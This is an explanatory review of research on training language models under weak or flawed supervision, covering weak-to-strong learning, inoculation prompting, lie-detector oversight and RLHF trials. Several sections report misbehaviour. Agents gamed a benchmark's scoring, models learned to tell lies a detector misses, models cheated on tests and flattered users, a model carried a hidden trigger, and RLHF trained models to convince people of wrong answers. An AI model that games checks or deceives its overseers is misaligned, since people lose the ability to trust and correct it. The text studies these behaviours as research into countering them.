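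Theory shows that in some circumstances, all of the student's disagreement with the teacher is a gain in accuracy. Suppose the task is to predict exam marks from hours of study, and the true relationship is a straight line. The teacher's predictions zigzag around that line, and the student can only draw straight lines. When the student fits the teacher's predictions as closely as it can, the zigzags cancel out and it recovers the true line. But if the teacher predicts marks that are too high for everybody who studies for long hours, the student learns the same error and its line is too steep.

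Charikar and colleagues turned this into an exact result in 2024, which Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, restate and extend. Let $f$ be the truth, $g$ the teacher's labels and $s$ what the student learns, and let the double bars stand for the size of a difference, so that their square is the mean squared difference. If the student finds the closest fit to $g$ among the patterns it can express, and the truth is one of those patterns, then for a linear student

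$$\lVert g-f\rVert^2 = \lVert s-f\rVert^2 + \lVert g-s\rVert^2$$

By Pythagoras' theorem, the teacher's error equals the student's error plus the disagreement between them. If the teacher's mean squared error is 5, and 4 of that comes from zigzags the student can't express, the student's error is 1. The gain of 4 equals the disagreement, so a developer can measure it without ground truth. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves a related result for penalties that compare probability distributions: the student beats the teacher by at least their disagreement. It also finds that the strong model shouldn't train for too long on weak labels, which fits what Burns and colleagues observed.

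The theory rests on demanding assumptions. If the student can represent the teacher's errors as well as the truth, it copies both and gains nothing. Large language models can represent almost any pattern, so they presumably avoid copying the errors because training is short and some patterns are easier to learn than others. If the student can't fully represent the truth, it will make some errors even when it trains on ground truth. Those errors reduce the gain, so the student's disagreement with the teacher no longer measures it. The theory explains how a student can outperform its teacher, but a developer can't use it to assume that the student is right when the two disagree.

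### Why the more accurate teacher can be the worse choice

If a student filters out some of its teacher's errors and inherits others, the teacher's overall accuracy only partly indicates how useful it is for training. Suppose one teacher has a mean squared error of 5, of which its student inherits 1. A second teacher has an error of only 3, but its student inherits all of it because the error consists entirely of patterns the student can express. The more accurate teacher therefore produces the less accurate student, with an error of 3 instead of 1.

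Li and Cai prove that, for a linear student, weighting several teachers by their own errors can give a result that is arbitrarily worse, relative to the best achievable excess error, than weighting them by the errors that the student inherits. In a simulated group of teachers, accuracy still partly predicted a teacher's value to the student. The rank correlation between the two was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did (1 would mean identical rankings).

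A developer can't estimate which errors the student will inherit from unlabelled data alone. Li and Cai construct two teachers and two possible truths such that each teacher's labels would be the same under either truth. Training on the first teacher's labels gives a student whose squared error is 1 higher than that teacher's under one truth and 3 lower under the other. Any amount of unlabelled data looks the same in both cases, so the developer needs some ground truth to choose between the teachers. The number of ground-truth labels needed depends on how many teachers she is comparing, not on the size of the student.

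These proofs cover squared error and linear students, and all the experiments use synthetic data. It is not yet known whether accuracy is this misleading for language models. But the argument is another reason to look at more than a labeller's score on a qualifying test.

### Keeping the labels that are probably right

A developer can also choose among a single teacher's labels instead of choosing among teachers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each weak label is correct. Its input is the teacher's internal state at the end of its answer, which can contain signs of an error that don't show in the answer itself. The network learns from a dataset with known answers, then scores the teacher's labels on a new dataset without known answers. The student trains only on the highest-scoring labels.

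The table shows some of the results. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters. For maths and general knowledge, the network was trained on one benchmark and scored labels on others. For chess, it was trained on some puzzles and scored labels on others from the same collection. Within each row, all the trained students received the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Untrained | Unfiltered weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Ground truth |
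|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition maths | Qwen3-1.7B → Qwen3-8B | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → OLMo2-13B | 0.0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → Qwen3-14B | 0.0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

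The benefit of filtering varies widely. It closed most of the gap for OLMo on general knowledge but added less than a point in the maths row, where unfiltered labels already worked well. The maths results also warrant some caution because Qwen models have improved on maths tests even with random rewards. Uzunoğlu and colleagues discuss this concern in an appendix.

The second row shows that PGR can count ability the student had before training as progress. The teacher in that row scored 52.6%, so the untrained student would already have a PGR of 0.78, and the student trained on unfiltered labels would have 0.97. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring progress from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. On that scale, training on unfiltered labels gives 87% of the gain from training on ground truth, and training on trusted labels gives 101%.

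In the last row, the student trained on weak labels scores higher than the one trained on ground truth, mostly because of which puzzles it saw. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official ones, the student still scored 43.6%, compared with 39.9% for official moves on puzzles that hadn't been selected for trust. The trusted puzzles were easier on average, but that can't fully explain the gain, because training on other puzzles of the same difficulty gave only 35.9%. Some of the teacher's trusted moves that differed from the official ones weren't errors, since a chess engine often rated them at least as good.

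Uzunoğlu and colleagues also repeated the process, using each trained student as the next teacher. At the end of this chain, Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% when it learned from the smallest model directly.

The method needs ground truth for a related task in the same format. A network trained on multiple-choice questions did much worse at judging chess moves. Applying the method to people would be harder, because a developer can't read a labeller's internal state. The developer could try to predict errors from observable signs, such as how long the labeller took or how often other labellers agreed, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave human labels to future work.

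### Using comparisons to repair the training data

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested training in which a weak model supplies both the demonstrations and the comparisons that follow them. The tasks were school maths problems, database queries, and a mix of ordinary instructions and unsafe requests. The models trained on this data ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

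Training on the weak demonstrations went fairly well, and the students outperformed their teachers. Further training on the weak comparisons with DPO added little or nothing, and sometimes made the models worse. The researchers attribute this to $\beta$, which sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model exploited errors in the comparisons when $\beta$ was low. With a high $\beta$, it stayed too close to the starting model to unlearn the mistakes it had picked up from the demonstrations.

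Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace. Each round has five steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the student on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the prompts in the half it didn't train on, so that it can't simply repeat memorised mistakes.
4. Ask the weak labeller to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
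5. Replace the demonstration if the labeller prefers the new answer, up to a limit of 15% of the dataset per round, starting with the choices the labeller is most confident about.

The developer then trains a fresh copy of the original model on the repaired data. Suppose 40% of the demonstrations and 50% of the new answers are correct, and when only one answer in a pair is correct, the labeller picks it 70% of the time. If we ignore the limit on replacements, one round raises the share of correct demonstrations from 40% to 55%.

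Ye and colleagues state that the data improves as long as the labeller picks the better answer more than half the time. This assumes the new answers are at least as good as the old ones. If only 30% of the new answers were correct, the labeller would have to pick the better answer in over 61% of pairs to avoid making the data worse.

Iterative label refinement did better than DPO in all four settings with weak models. A wrong comparison does limited damage in this method because it adds at most one bad demonstration to the dataset, and the next model starts afresh. The comparisons were still necessary, since performance fell when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without comparing them first. One of the four settings used BIRD, the database-query collection in which Zhu and Kang found many errors, so the scores from that setting are less reliable than the others.

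The researchers also tried iterative label refinement with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and 30 to 60 seconds for each comparison. One worker, asked to explain the term "random forest", described an unmapped forest in nature. Another worker later replaced this with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method. After two rounds, iterative label refinement had again improved the model more than DPO had, as judged by GPT-4o.

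The results most resembled the simulations with unreliable demonstrations but reliable comparisons. People in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still recognise better ones. The trial is therefore encouraging for tasks that people can judge quickly, but it doesn't test tasks that they couldn't judge however long they had. The researchers also tested only DPO, so RLHF with a separate reward model might behave differently.

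### Rewarding answers that help predict other answers

Peer prediction doesn't require anyone to judge individual answers. Economists developed such methods to reward people for honest reports that nobody can check against the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies the idea to language models, with a score based on how well the models' answers help to predict one another. A small model can make these predictions even if it couldn't answer the questions itself.

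In one experiment, the researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had been deliberately trained to be less truthful. Training it on peer-prediction rewards restored most of the lost truthfulness, although the model computing the rewards had only 0.135 billion parameters and no special training. The researchers also compared peer prediction with the usual approach of asking a language model to judge answers directly. Direct judges did worse than guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more resistant to deception as the size gap grew, even beyond a factor of 100.

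These results suggest that a weak judge can be more useful for detecting patterns across answers than for deciding whether a single answer is right. The approach partly resembles Dawid and Skene's method, which estimates how reliable labellers are from how much they agree. A shared misconception could be a problem for both.

### AI agents search for a better method

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to do weak-to-strong training. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the test added pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. The researchers set aside two further tasks, checking maths solutions and checking computer programs, to see whether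 the methods would transfer.

Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Each copy received a different, loosely worded direction to explore, and they shared their findings in a forum. The best method they found had a PGR of 0.97.

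One of the other methods, called the EM posterior, reached 0.78. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, the kind of alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used, and a posterior is a probability updated in the light of evidence. The method works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the answers. Record how strongly it leans each way.
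2. Describe each pair by the teacher's confidence, the student's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between wordings, and whether teacher and student agree.
3. Estimate how often the teacher is right on pairs with that description, by finding the error rates that make its actual labels most probable.
4. Combine the teacher's label with the student's leaning, giving the teacher more weight where it seems reliable.
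5. Train the student on the combined labels, softening those that remain uncertain.
6. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and the labels, then train again. Repeat this twice.

Suppose the untrained student gives answer A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right only 60% of the time on pairs of this kind, the chance that A is better becomes

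$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.4}{0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.6} \approx 0.61$$

so the combined label still favours A. If the teacher is right 90% of the time on such pairs, the chance falls to about 0.21 and the label changes to B. Unlike a correction that assumes one error rate for the whole dataset, this method can allow for a teacher that is reliable on some kinds of pair and unreliable on others. But it has only the student's opinion to compare the teacher's with, so it can't detect an error they share.

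The agents' methods transferred unevenly. According to Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about double the human-tuned result. A second method scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that this method relied heavily on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker for code.

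They then tried the EM posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. The gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The untrained model favoured one answer over the other too weakly to correct many labels. The researchers had asked it to choose A or B immediately, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. Anthropic's announcement describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the research post identifies the method tested as the EM posterior, so the result reveals little about how the method that scored 0.97 would perform.

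The 0.97 figure is probably somewhat too high. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were in effect tuning their methods on the test data. They also found ways to game the scoring, though Anthropic says it disqualified the entries it caught. The scores on maths and code are better evidence because the agents had developed the methods on chat data. However, the researchers still allowed some tuning of the settings for each new task.

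The comparison with the human result also needs care, because another of the agents' methods scored 0.68 even though it is close to one of the methods behind the human score of 0.23. The agents' method trained the student first on the half of the labels that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. Either small details of training matter a great deal, or repeated scoring gave the agents a large advantage.

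### Where the comparison with people may fail

Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic. One is that future models may imitate human errors more easily than present-day models imitate a small model's errors. Large language models train on enormous amounts of human writing, including human mistakes, so they become good at predicting what people will say. They get much less training in predicting a smaller model's mistakes. In the experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did. With human labellers this trend could reverse, because a more capable model may be better at predicting which answers a person will wrongly approve.

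The other reason is that the student may already have seen good answers to the test questions. Its training text contains plenty of correct answers to simple science questions, so weak labels may only have to get the student to use what it has already learned. For questions that no person can answer, the text would contain no such answers. The researchers offer one piece of evidence that this prior exposure isn't essential. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to teach newer vision models that had never seen image labels during pretraining, and the students did much better than AlexNet.

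The teacher's errors may also differ in kind from a human labeller's. A small model usually errs because it lacks ability, while people may also err because they prefer answers that are assertive or agree with them. In early experiments by Burns and colleagues, students recovered less of the gap when the teacher's errors were easier to imitate, though the confidence loss could still help. Errors that follow simple features of an answer are probably among the easiest to imitate, and some researchers have designed methods specifically for such consistent errors. In many of these studies, the teacher had also learned its task from ground truth, which nobody could provide for questions beyond human ability.

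Most of these experiments also leave out the stage of RLHF where errors do the most damage, when a model is trained against the reward model. The teacher labels a fixed set of examples, and the researchers measure how accurately the student classifies new ones. Burns and colleagues didn't test that later stage with the student as the reward model, and they list it as a question for later work. A student with a high PGR could still make the rare, persuasive errors that such training can amplify.

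## Experiments on labels that are wrong in a consistent way

Researchers can't choose which mistakes a weak model makes when it labels data. To test whether training can stop a model from adopting a particular mistake, they introduce that mistake deliberately. For example, they might reward a model for agreeing with users who are wrong, then count how often the trained model does it. Averaging over more labels doesn't remove a consistent error, and strong optimisation can amplify it.

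### One flattering answer, three places to intervene

Suppose a user writes, "February 1900 had 29 days because it was a leap year, right?" One answer is that 1900 wasn't a leap year, so February had 28 days. The other is "Exactly, well remembered!" A labeller who likes answers that agree with the user picks the flattering one. If most labellers do the same, ordinary training teaches the model to agree with users.

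Three methods try to prevent this. Evaluation-conditioned training describes the labeller in the training prompt. Inoculation prompting asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt. Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD) tries to correct the label instead of changing the prompt.

| | Evaluation-conditioned training | Inoculation prompting | SOLiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to the training prompt | "The evaluator likes agreement" | "Behave as if the user is right" | Nothing |
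| Answer that training favours | The flattering one | The flattering one | The correction, if the detector flags the flattery |
| Added to the prompt after training | "The evaluator checks every fact" | Nothing | Nothing |
| What the developer needs in advance | An accurate description of the evaluator | A name for the flaw | A reliable detector |

Evaluation-conditioned training and inoculation prompting both rely on the idea that if the added text accounts for the flattery, training can tie the flattery to that text instead of making the model flatter everybody.

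### Telling the model who is judging

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, August 2026) introduced the method of that name and tested it on sycophancy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A user offers an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the model says only whether the user is correct or incorrect. The user is right about half the time. Each training prompt starts with a label such as "Suggestibility Level = 80%", which describes how much the simulated evaluator likes agreement. The evaluator's actual suggestibility, $s$, varies between 0.5 and 1.5, which the label shows as 33% to 100%. The reward depends on $s$ as follows:

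| | Model says "correct" | Model says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| User is right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| User is wrong | $s$ | 1 |

When the label is above 67%, $s$ is above 1 and the evaluator gives a higher reward for approving a wrong answer than for correcting it. After training, the researchers set the label to 0%, a level that had not appeared in training.

They compared this with training without labels and with training on shuffled labels, which had no connection to the actual rewards. In both cases, the model wrongly approved the user's answer on about 48% of problems, much like the untrained model (47%). Only about half of the users' answers were wrong, so the model apparently approved nearly all of the wrong ones. With correct labels, wrongful approvals fell to 22% and accuracy rose from about 50% to 74%. These are averages over nine runs, six of which learned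 to follow the label while the other three stayed sycophantic.

The reward table explains why the comparison models learned so little. Suggestibility averaged 1, so without a meaningful label, approving a wrong answer earned as much reward on average as correcting it. With correct labels, the model could learn that corrections earned more whenever the label was below 67%, and then only had to continue that pattern down to 0%. A harder test would use only evaluators who prefer agreement, so that correcting a wrong answer never earned more than approving it.

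The other experiment was about political bias. Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and named the viewpoint in each prompt. They then asked the model for answers under a new label, "UNBIASED". An AI grader judged that the model treated 65% of 1,350 pairs of opposing requests even-handedly, compared with about 50% for models trained without labels or with shuffled ones.

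However, the untrained model scored 82% when given the same unbiased instruction, so the biased training data still did harm, and the labels prevented a little under half of it. The untrained model refused more requests, about 9% versus 0.5%. The grader also came from the same model family as the model that wrote the training answers, so Harris and colleagues treat the scores as only a rough guide.

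They discuss two objections. One is that no description of an evaluator will be perfectly accurate, so the model may learn whatever the description leaves out. They reply that describing how one gives feedback is easier than giving perfect feedback. Such a description is also much less demanding than the full record of the labeller's beliefs that Lang and Forré require.

The other objection is that a model may use the label only to work out which real evaluator is judging it. Describing an ideal evaluator who doesn't exist might then have little effect. Harris and colleagues expect the model to take such descriptions at least partly at face value, but they are unsure. Their experiments don't settle the question, because both used simple labels and tasks where the model answers only once.

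### Asking for the flaw during training

Two teams independently discovered inoculation prompting in 2025. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025) tested it on training data that taught a model both something useful and something unwanted. In their sycophancy task, Gemma 2B, a small model, learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Each training prompt contained a user's proposed solution, and each training answer praised the user, confirmed the solution and then worked through the steps.

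These confirmations were all correct because the user was always right. But the model also learned to confirm wrong solutions, since its training data contained no examples of users making mistakes. A model can therefore learn a consistent error even if every label it was trained on is correct.

To inoculate the model, the researchers added a sentence such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to every training prompt and removed it after training. Most instructions of this kind reduced sycophancy, usually at a small cost in accuracy on the task. The method also worked on three other flaws:

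- **Cheating on tests.** Qwen-2-7B learned from programs that only produced the output one test expected. With two of the four instructions tried, it wrote more correct programs after this training than before it, although every training example was a cheat.
- **A false pattern in restaurant reviews.** In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a high score. The best instruction recovered most of the accuracy that this pattern cost the model.
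- **Abusive replies.** The data consisted of persuasive but hostile posts from an online debating forum. Four of the five instructions made the model's own replies less hostile than a comparison method did, which trained on unchanged prompts and added a safety instruction only afterwards.

In a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the prompts mentioned capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with normal lettering.

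Their explanation is that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, and training changes a model less when an example is less surprising. Suppose the model gives the flattering answer about 1900 a probability $p$ of 10% under the ordinary prompt, but 90% when told to behave as if the user is right. With the usual penalty, $-\log p$, the push towards that answer is proportional to $1-p$. The instruction reduces $1-p$ from 0.9 to 0.1, so training pushes the model towards flattery much less.

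To test this, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that a character named Alice writes in capitals and another named Bob writes in Spanish. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to the flaw, such as "Answer in English", did much worse than relevant ones. Riché and Warncke later attributed part of the benefit to training under any fixed prompt, since removing that prompt weakens whatever the model learned with it.

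If the explanation is right, the best instruction should be the one that most strongly brings out the flaw before training. In four of the five cases that Wichers and colleagues checked, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it worked, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The prediction failed for the Qwen-2 model, which hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions. The wording can also matter in ways that are hard to predict. On the sycophancy task, changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit.

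### The flaw can come back

Inoculation keeps a flaw out of the model's ordinary behaviour, but the model may still show it when a prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) repeated several of these tests on newer models with about 30 billion parameters. Their version of the method also mixes in examples without the flaw, which may account for part of the improvement. The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the flaw. The two right-hand columns are for prompts that include the inoculation instruction or something close to it.

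| Planted flaw and model | Ordinary training | Inoculated | Inoculated, instruction present | Untrained, instruction present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tests, Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 75.6% | 31.5% |
| Cheating on tests, OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 80.9% | 40.1% |
| Confirming wrong answers, Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% | 50.3% | 51% |
| Confirming wrong answers, OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% | 32.9% | 19% |

Inoculation nearly eliminated cheating under ordinary prompts, but most of it returned when a user typed the instruction. Even then, the inoculated models cheated less than models with ordinary training, which cheated over 90% of the time. Inoculation had a weaker effect on sycophancy, reducing it by about two-fifths in Qwen and hardly at all in OLMo.

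Africa and Holmes then tried replacing the English instruction with an invented word that users can't type. This reduced the cheating that a typed instruction could bring back, but it failed on sycophancy. Qwen still confirmed 27.4% of wrong answers under ordinary prompts, and OLMo confirmed more of them than it did after ordinary training.

A harmless prompt can also bring a flaw back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching details of Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer. After ordinary training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a prompt used the same answer format. The researchers inoculated other copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies almost never claimed to be Hitler without that instruction but nearly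 always did with it. Some also claimed to be Hitler when told the opposite, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

In many of these experiments, the model trained on another model's answers. RLHF uses the model's own answers, which may reduce the problem. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own answers, it gave harmful replies to unrelated questions 11.6% of the time when given the inoculation instruction, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the instruction no longer had any effect on the model trained on its own answers. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers didn't substantially help when the instruction was longer.

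Results from reinforcement learning are mixed. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole in nearly every answer they gave during training, but almost never did so once the researchers removed the inoculation text. Africa and Holmes cite another study in which inoculation gave only partial protection. They also report that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup safeguard for Claude Mythos Preview.

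Wichers and colleagues also found that two of the six models they tested became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Their early results on two of the tasks suggested that the protection weakens as training goes on, possibly because training gradually changes how the model interprets the instruction. However, adding the instruction to data without the flaw did not significantly harm performance on the tasks, so a developer doesn't have to know which examples are bad.

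### Sending suspicious answers to a better labeller

SOLiD is for developers who can afford only a few labels from experts who recognise a lie, and who get the rest from cheaper labellers who often don't. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, set out the method:

1. Experts mark a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. The developer trains a detector to tell the two apart from the model's internal state at the end of each answer.
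3. The detector scores every answer in the preference data.
4. Experts judge the answers that it flags, and cheaper labellers judge the rest.
5. The developer uses the resulting labels for RLHF. The detector plays no further part.

In the leap-year example, the detector would have to flag "Exactly, well remembered!" so that an expert sees it and prefers the correction. This can work only if the model's internal state reflects that the user is wrong. If the model also treats 1900 as a leap year internally, its answer is a mistake rather than a lie, so there is no lie for the detector to flag.

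Cundy and Gleave tested the method on DolusChat, a collection of 65,000 user questions about facts given in the model's prompt. Each question has one truthful answer and one that contradicts those facts. In one example, an app had recommended unsuitable content to children, and the deceptive answer told an executive that nothing unusual had happened. The researchers simulated the labellers with fixed rewards of 2 for a lie that the detector misses, 1 for the truth and −1 for a lie that it flags. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these labellers prefer a missed lie to the truth 73% of the time and a flagged lie to the truth 12% of the time.

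Labels can favour honesty on average and still teach a model to lie. If a detector catches 60% of lies, labellers choose the truth in about $0.6 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.27 = 64\%$ of comparisons. A model that couldn't tell missed lies from flagged ones would learn to be honest. But missed lies get a higher reward than the truth, so a model that learns which lies the detector misses can increase its reward by telling them. The persuasive answers in the earlier calculation came to dominate in the same way.

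In the experiments, training produced mostly honest models when the detector was sensitive enough or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest starting point. When neither condition held, reinforcement learning could produce models that lied in most of their answers, usually without being detected. DPO produced far fewer lies with the same labels. It trains on a fixed set of answers, so the model has less opportunity to learn which lies the detector misses.

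### Results with larger models

In June 2026, the same research group, FAR.AI, published *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), which covers models with up to 405 billion parameters. The paper measured the share of a trained model's answers that were both deceptive and undetected. With detectors set to catch 99% of lies in the labelling data, this share fell from 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 14% for the largest model. Few runs used the largest model, but the trend holds without it as long as the detector catches at least 80% of lies.

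Larger models could have done worse, because a more capable reward model can learn the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies more accurately. This did happen with the less sensitive detectors. It was offset because the larger language models lied less before reinforcement learning began, and the KL limit kept them close to that starting point.

The method's main practical weakness is false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their detectors to catch 90% of the lies in DolusChat. A detector trained on DolusChat wrongly flagged 0.3% of Llama's honest answers, while one trained on simple true and false statements flagged 14%. For Qwen, detectors trained on a different dataset about lying flagged between 43% and 67% of its honest answers.

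If 50 out of 1,000 answers are lies, each detector sends the experts 45 of them. The best detector also sends about 3 honest answers, the one with a 14% false-alarm rate sends about 133, and the Qwen detectors send between roughly 410 and 640. With the Qwen detectors, the experts therefore read about half of the data or more, which the method was meant to avoid. The detector also did badly at judging the trained model's own answers when it was trained on other models' writing.

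A cheaper variant doesn't use experts and gives every flagged answer a low reward. It kept undetected deception about as low as the full method did, even in a test where the detector flagged up to about half of the honest answers. But Hollinsworth and colleagues didn't measure how training affected the models' other abilities, so penalising so many honest answers could do harm that these results don't show.

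The setting was also simpler than real labelling. Every pair contained one truthful answer and one deceptive one, whereas a real pair may contain two truthful answers or two deceptive ones. The lies contradicted facts in the prompt, so an attentive reader could have caught them without a detector. The experiments didn't include lies that can't be recognised from the text, which are the ones developers would most want a detector to catch.

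### What planted flaws leave untested

Researchers who plant a flaw in labels can name it, describe the evaluator exactly and produce ground truth whenever they need it. A developer working with real labels may not know they have a flaw. For example, OpenAI's release tests for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o didn't cover sycophancy, so the company would have had little reason to inoculate against it.

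Developers sometimes need only a rough idea of the flaw to counter it. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The same sentence worked for insecure code, cheating on tasks and even a harmless dataset of unusual tastes in art. In another test, they trained a model on data that made it misbehave whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. An instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" blocked most of the effect, but instructions that didn't mention a trigger worked much less well, so the developer still had to suspect that one existed.

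Developers can use a lie detector without knowing why labellers are misled by an answer. It could flag a lie whether the labeller was swayed by flattery, a confident tone or an invented source. But it would miss errors that the model represents as true, and it isn't designed to catch answers that flatter the user but contain nothing false.

Planted flaws are also unusually easy to target. An experiment typically has one flaw, which appears in much or all of the data. Real labellers may favour agreement, confidence and length at the same time, and each preference may decide only a small share of their choices. Inoculating a model against agreement wouldn't stop it from learning to sound confident. Developers also need a test for the flaw to find out which instruction works best, and they can't write one for a flaw they haven't thought of.

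When a method is tested on a deliberately planted flaw, failure to remove the flaw is stronger evidence than success. If a method can't remove sycophancy when its designers know exactly what to look for, it is unlikely to remove a similar flaw they don't know about. Success shows only that the method can work when its designers have the right information.

Evaluation-conditioned training might still help with unknown flaws, because a description of an ideal evaluator doesn't have to list everything that real evaluators get wrong. Harris and colleagues' experiments don't test this, because their final labels, 0% suggestibility and "UNBIASED", each described the absence of the flaw the researchers had planted. A more direct test would have one team plant a flaw and another try to train the model well without being told what it was.

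## Human trials of whether training on approval makes models misleading

Researchers who plant a flaw know that training will reward it, but ordinary training on human approval might also make a model misleading without anyone intending it. Testing this requires people to judge a model's answers from before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran such a trial in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* and reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people but no better at their tasks. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, published the paper in 2025. A year later, its blog track published a re-examination by three other researchers, who found what they consider major bugs in the training.

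### Two tasks and three rewards

The first task was to answer questions from QuALITY, a reading comprehension dataset with passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. Three to five people with no time limit set the answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task was to write Python programs for problems from a collection called APPS. Each problem had an average of 34 unit tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

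The researchers used Llama-2-7B for reading and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming. They trained each model to imitate good answers, then applied reinforcement learning, and compared the versions before and after reinforcement learning.

The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts, collected for an earlier study, on arguments about QuALITY questions. The other was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had judged programs by writing 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test reward correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one person's verdicts did with another's (0.63).

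Thirty-five freelancers hired through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, judged the reading answers. They had three minutes per question, with the passage on the screen. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced an answer, and nobody saw the same question twice. Before the trial, the researchers dropped 10 of 45 reading judges, mainly for low accuracy or blind agreement with the model, and 10 of 20 programming judges for cheating or carelessness.

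### What changed after training

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Share of verdicts that were wrong | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, QuALITY verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rate can't have risen because the model failed on different questions.

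True accuracy hardly changed. With the Chatbot Arena reward, out of every 100 answers, correct answers fell by 1.8, while approvals rose by 9.4 and mistaken verdicts rose by 7.4. Together, these figures imply that people approved about 9.3 more wrong answers and 0.1 more correct ones.

Error rates rose for 71% of the reading judges under one reward and 76% under the other, and for 90% of the programming judges, so the result didn't depend on a few gullible judges. The judges also put in at least as much effort with the trained model. On reading they used the full three minutes for both versions, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

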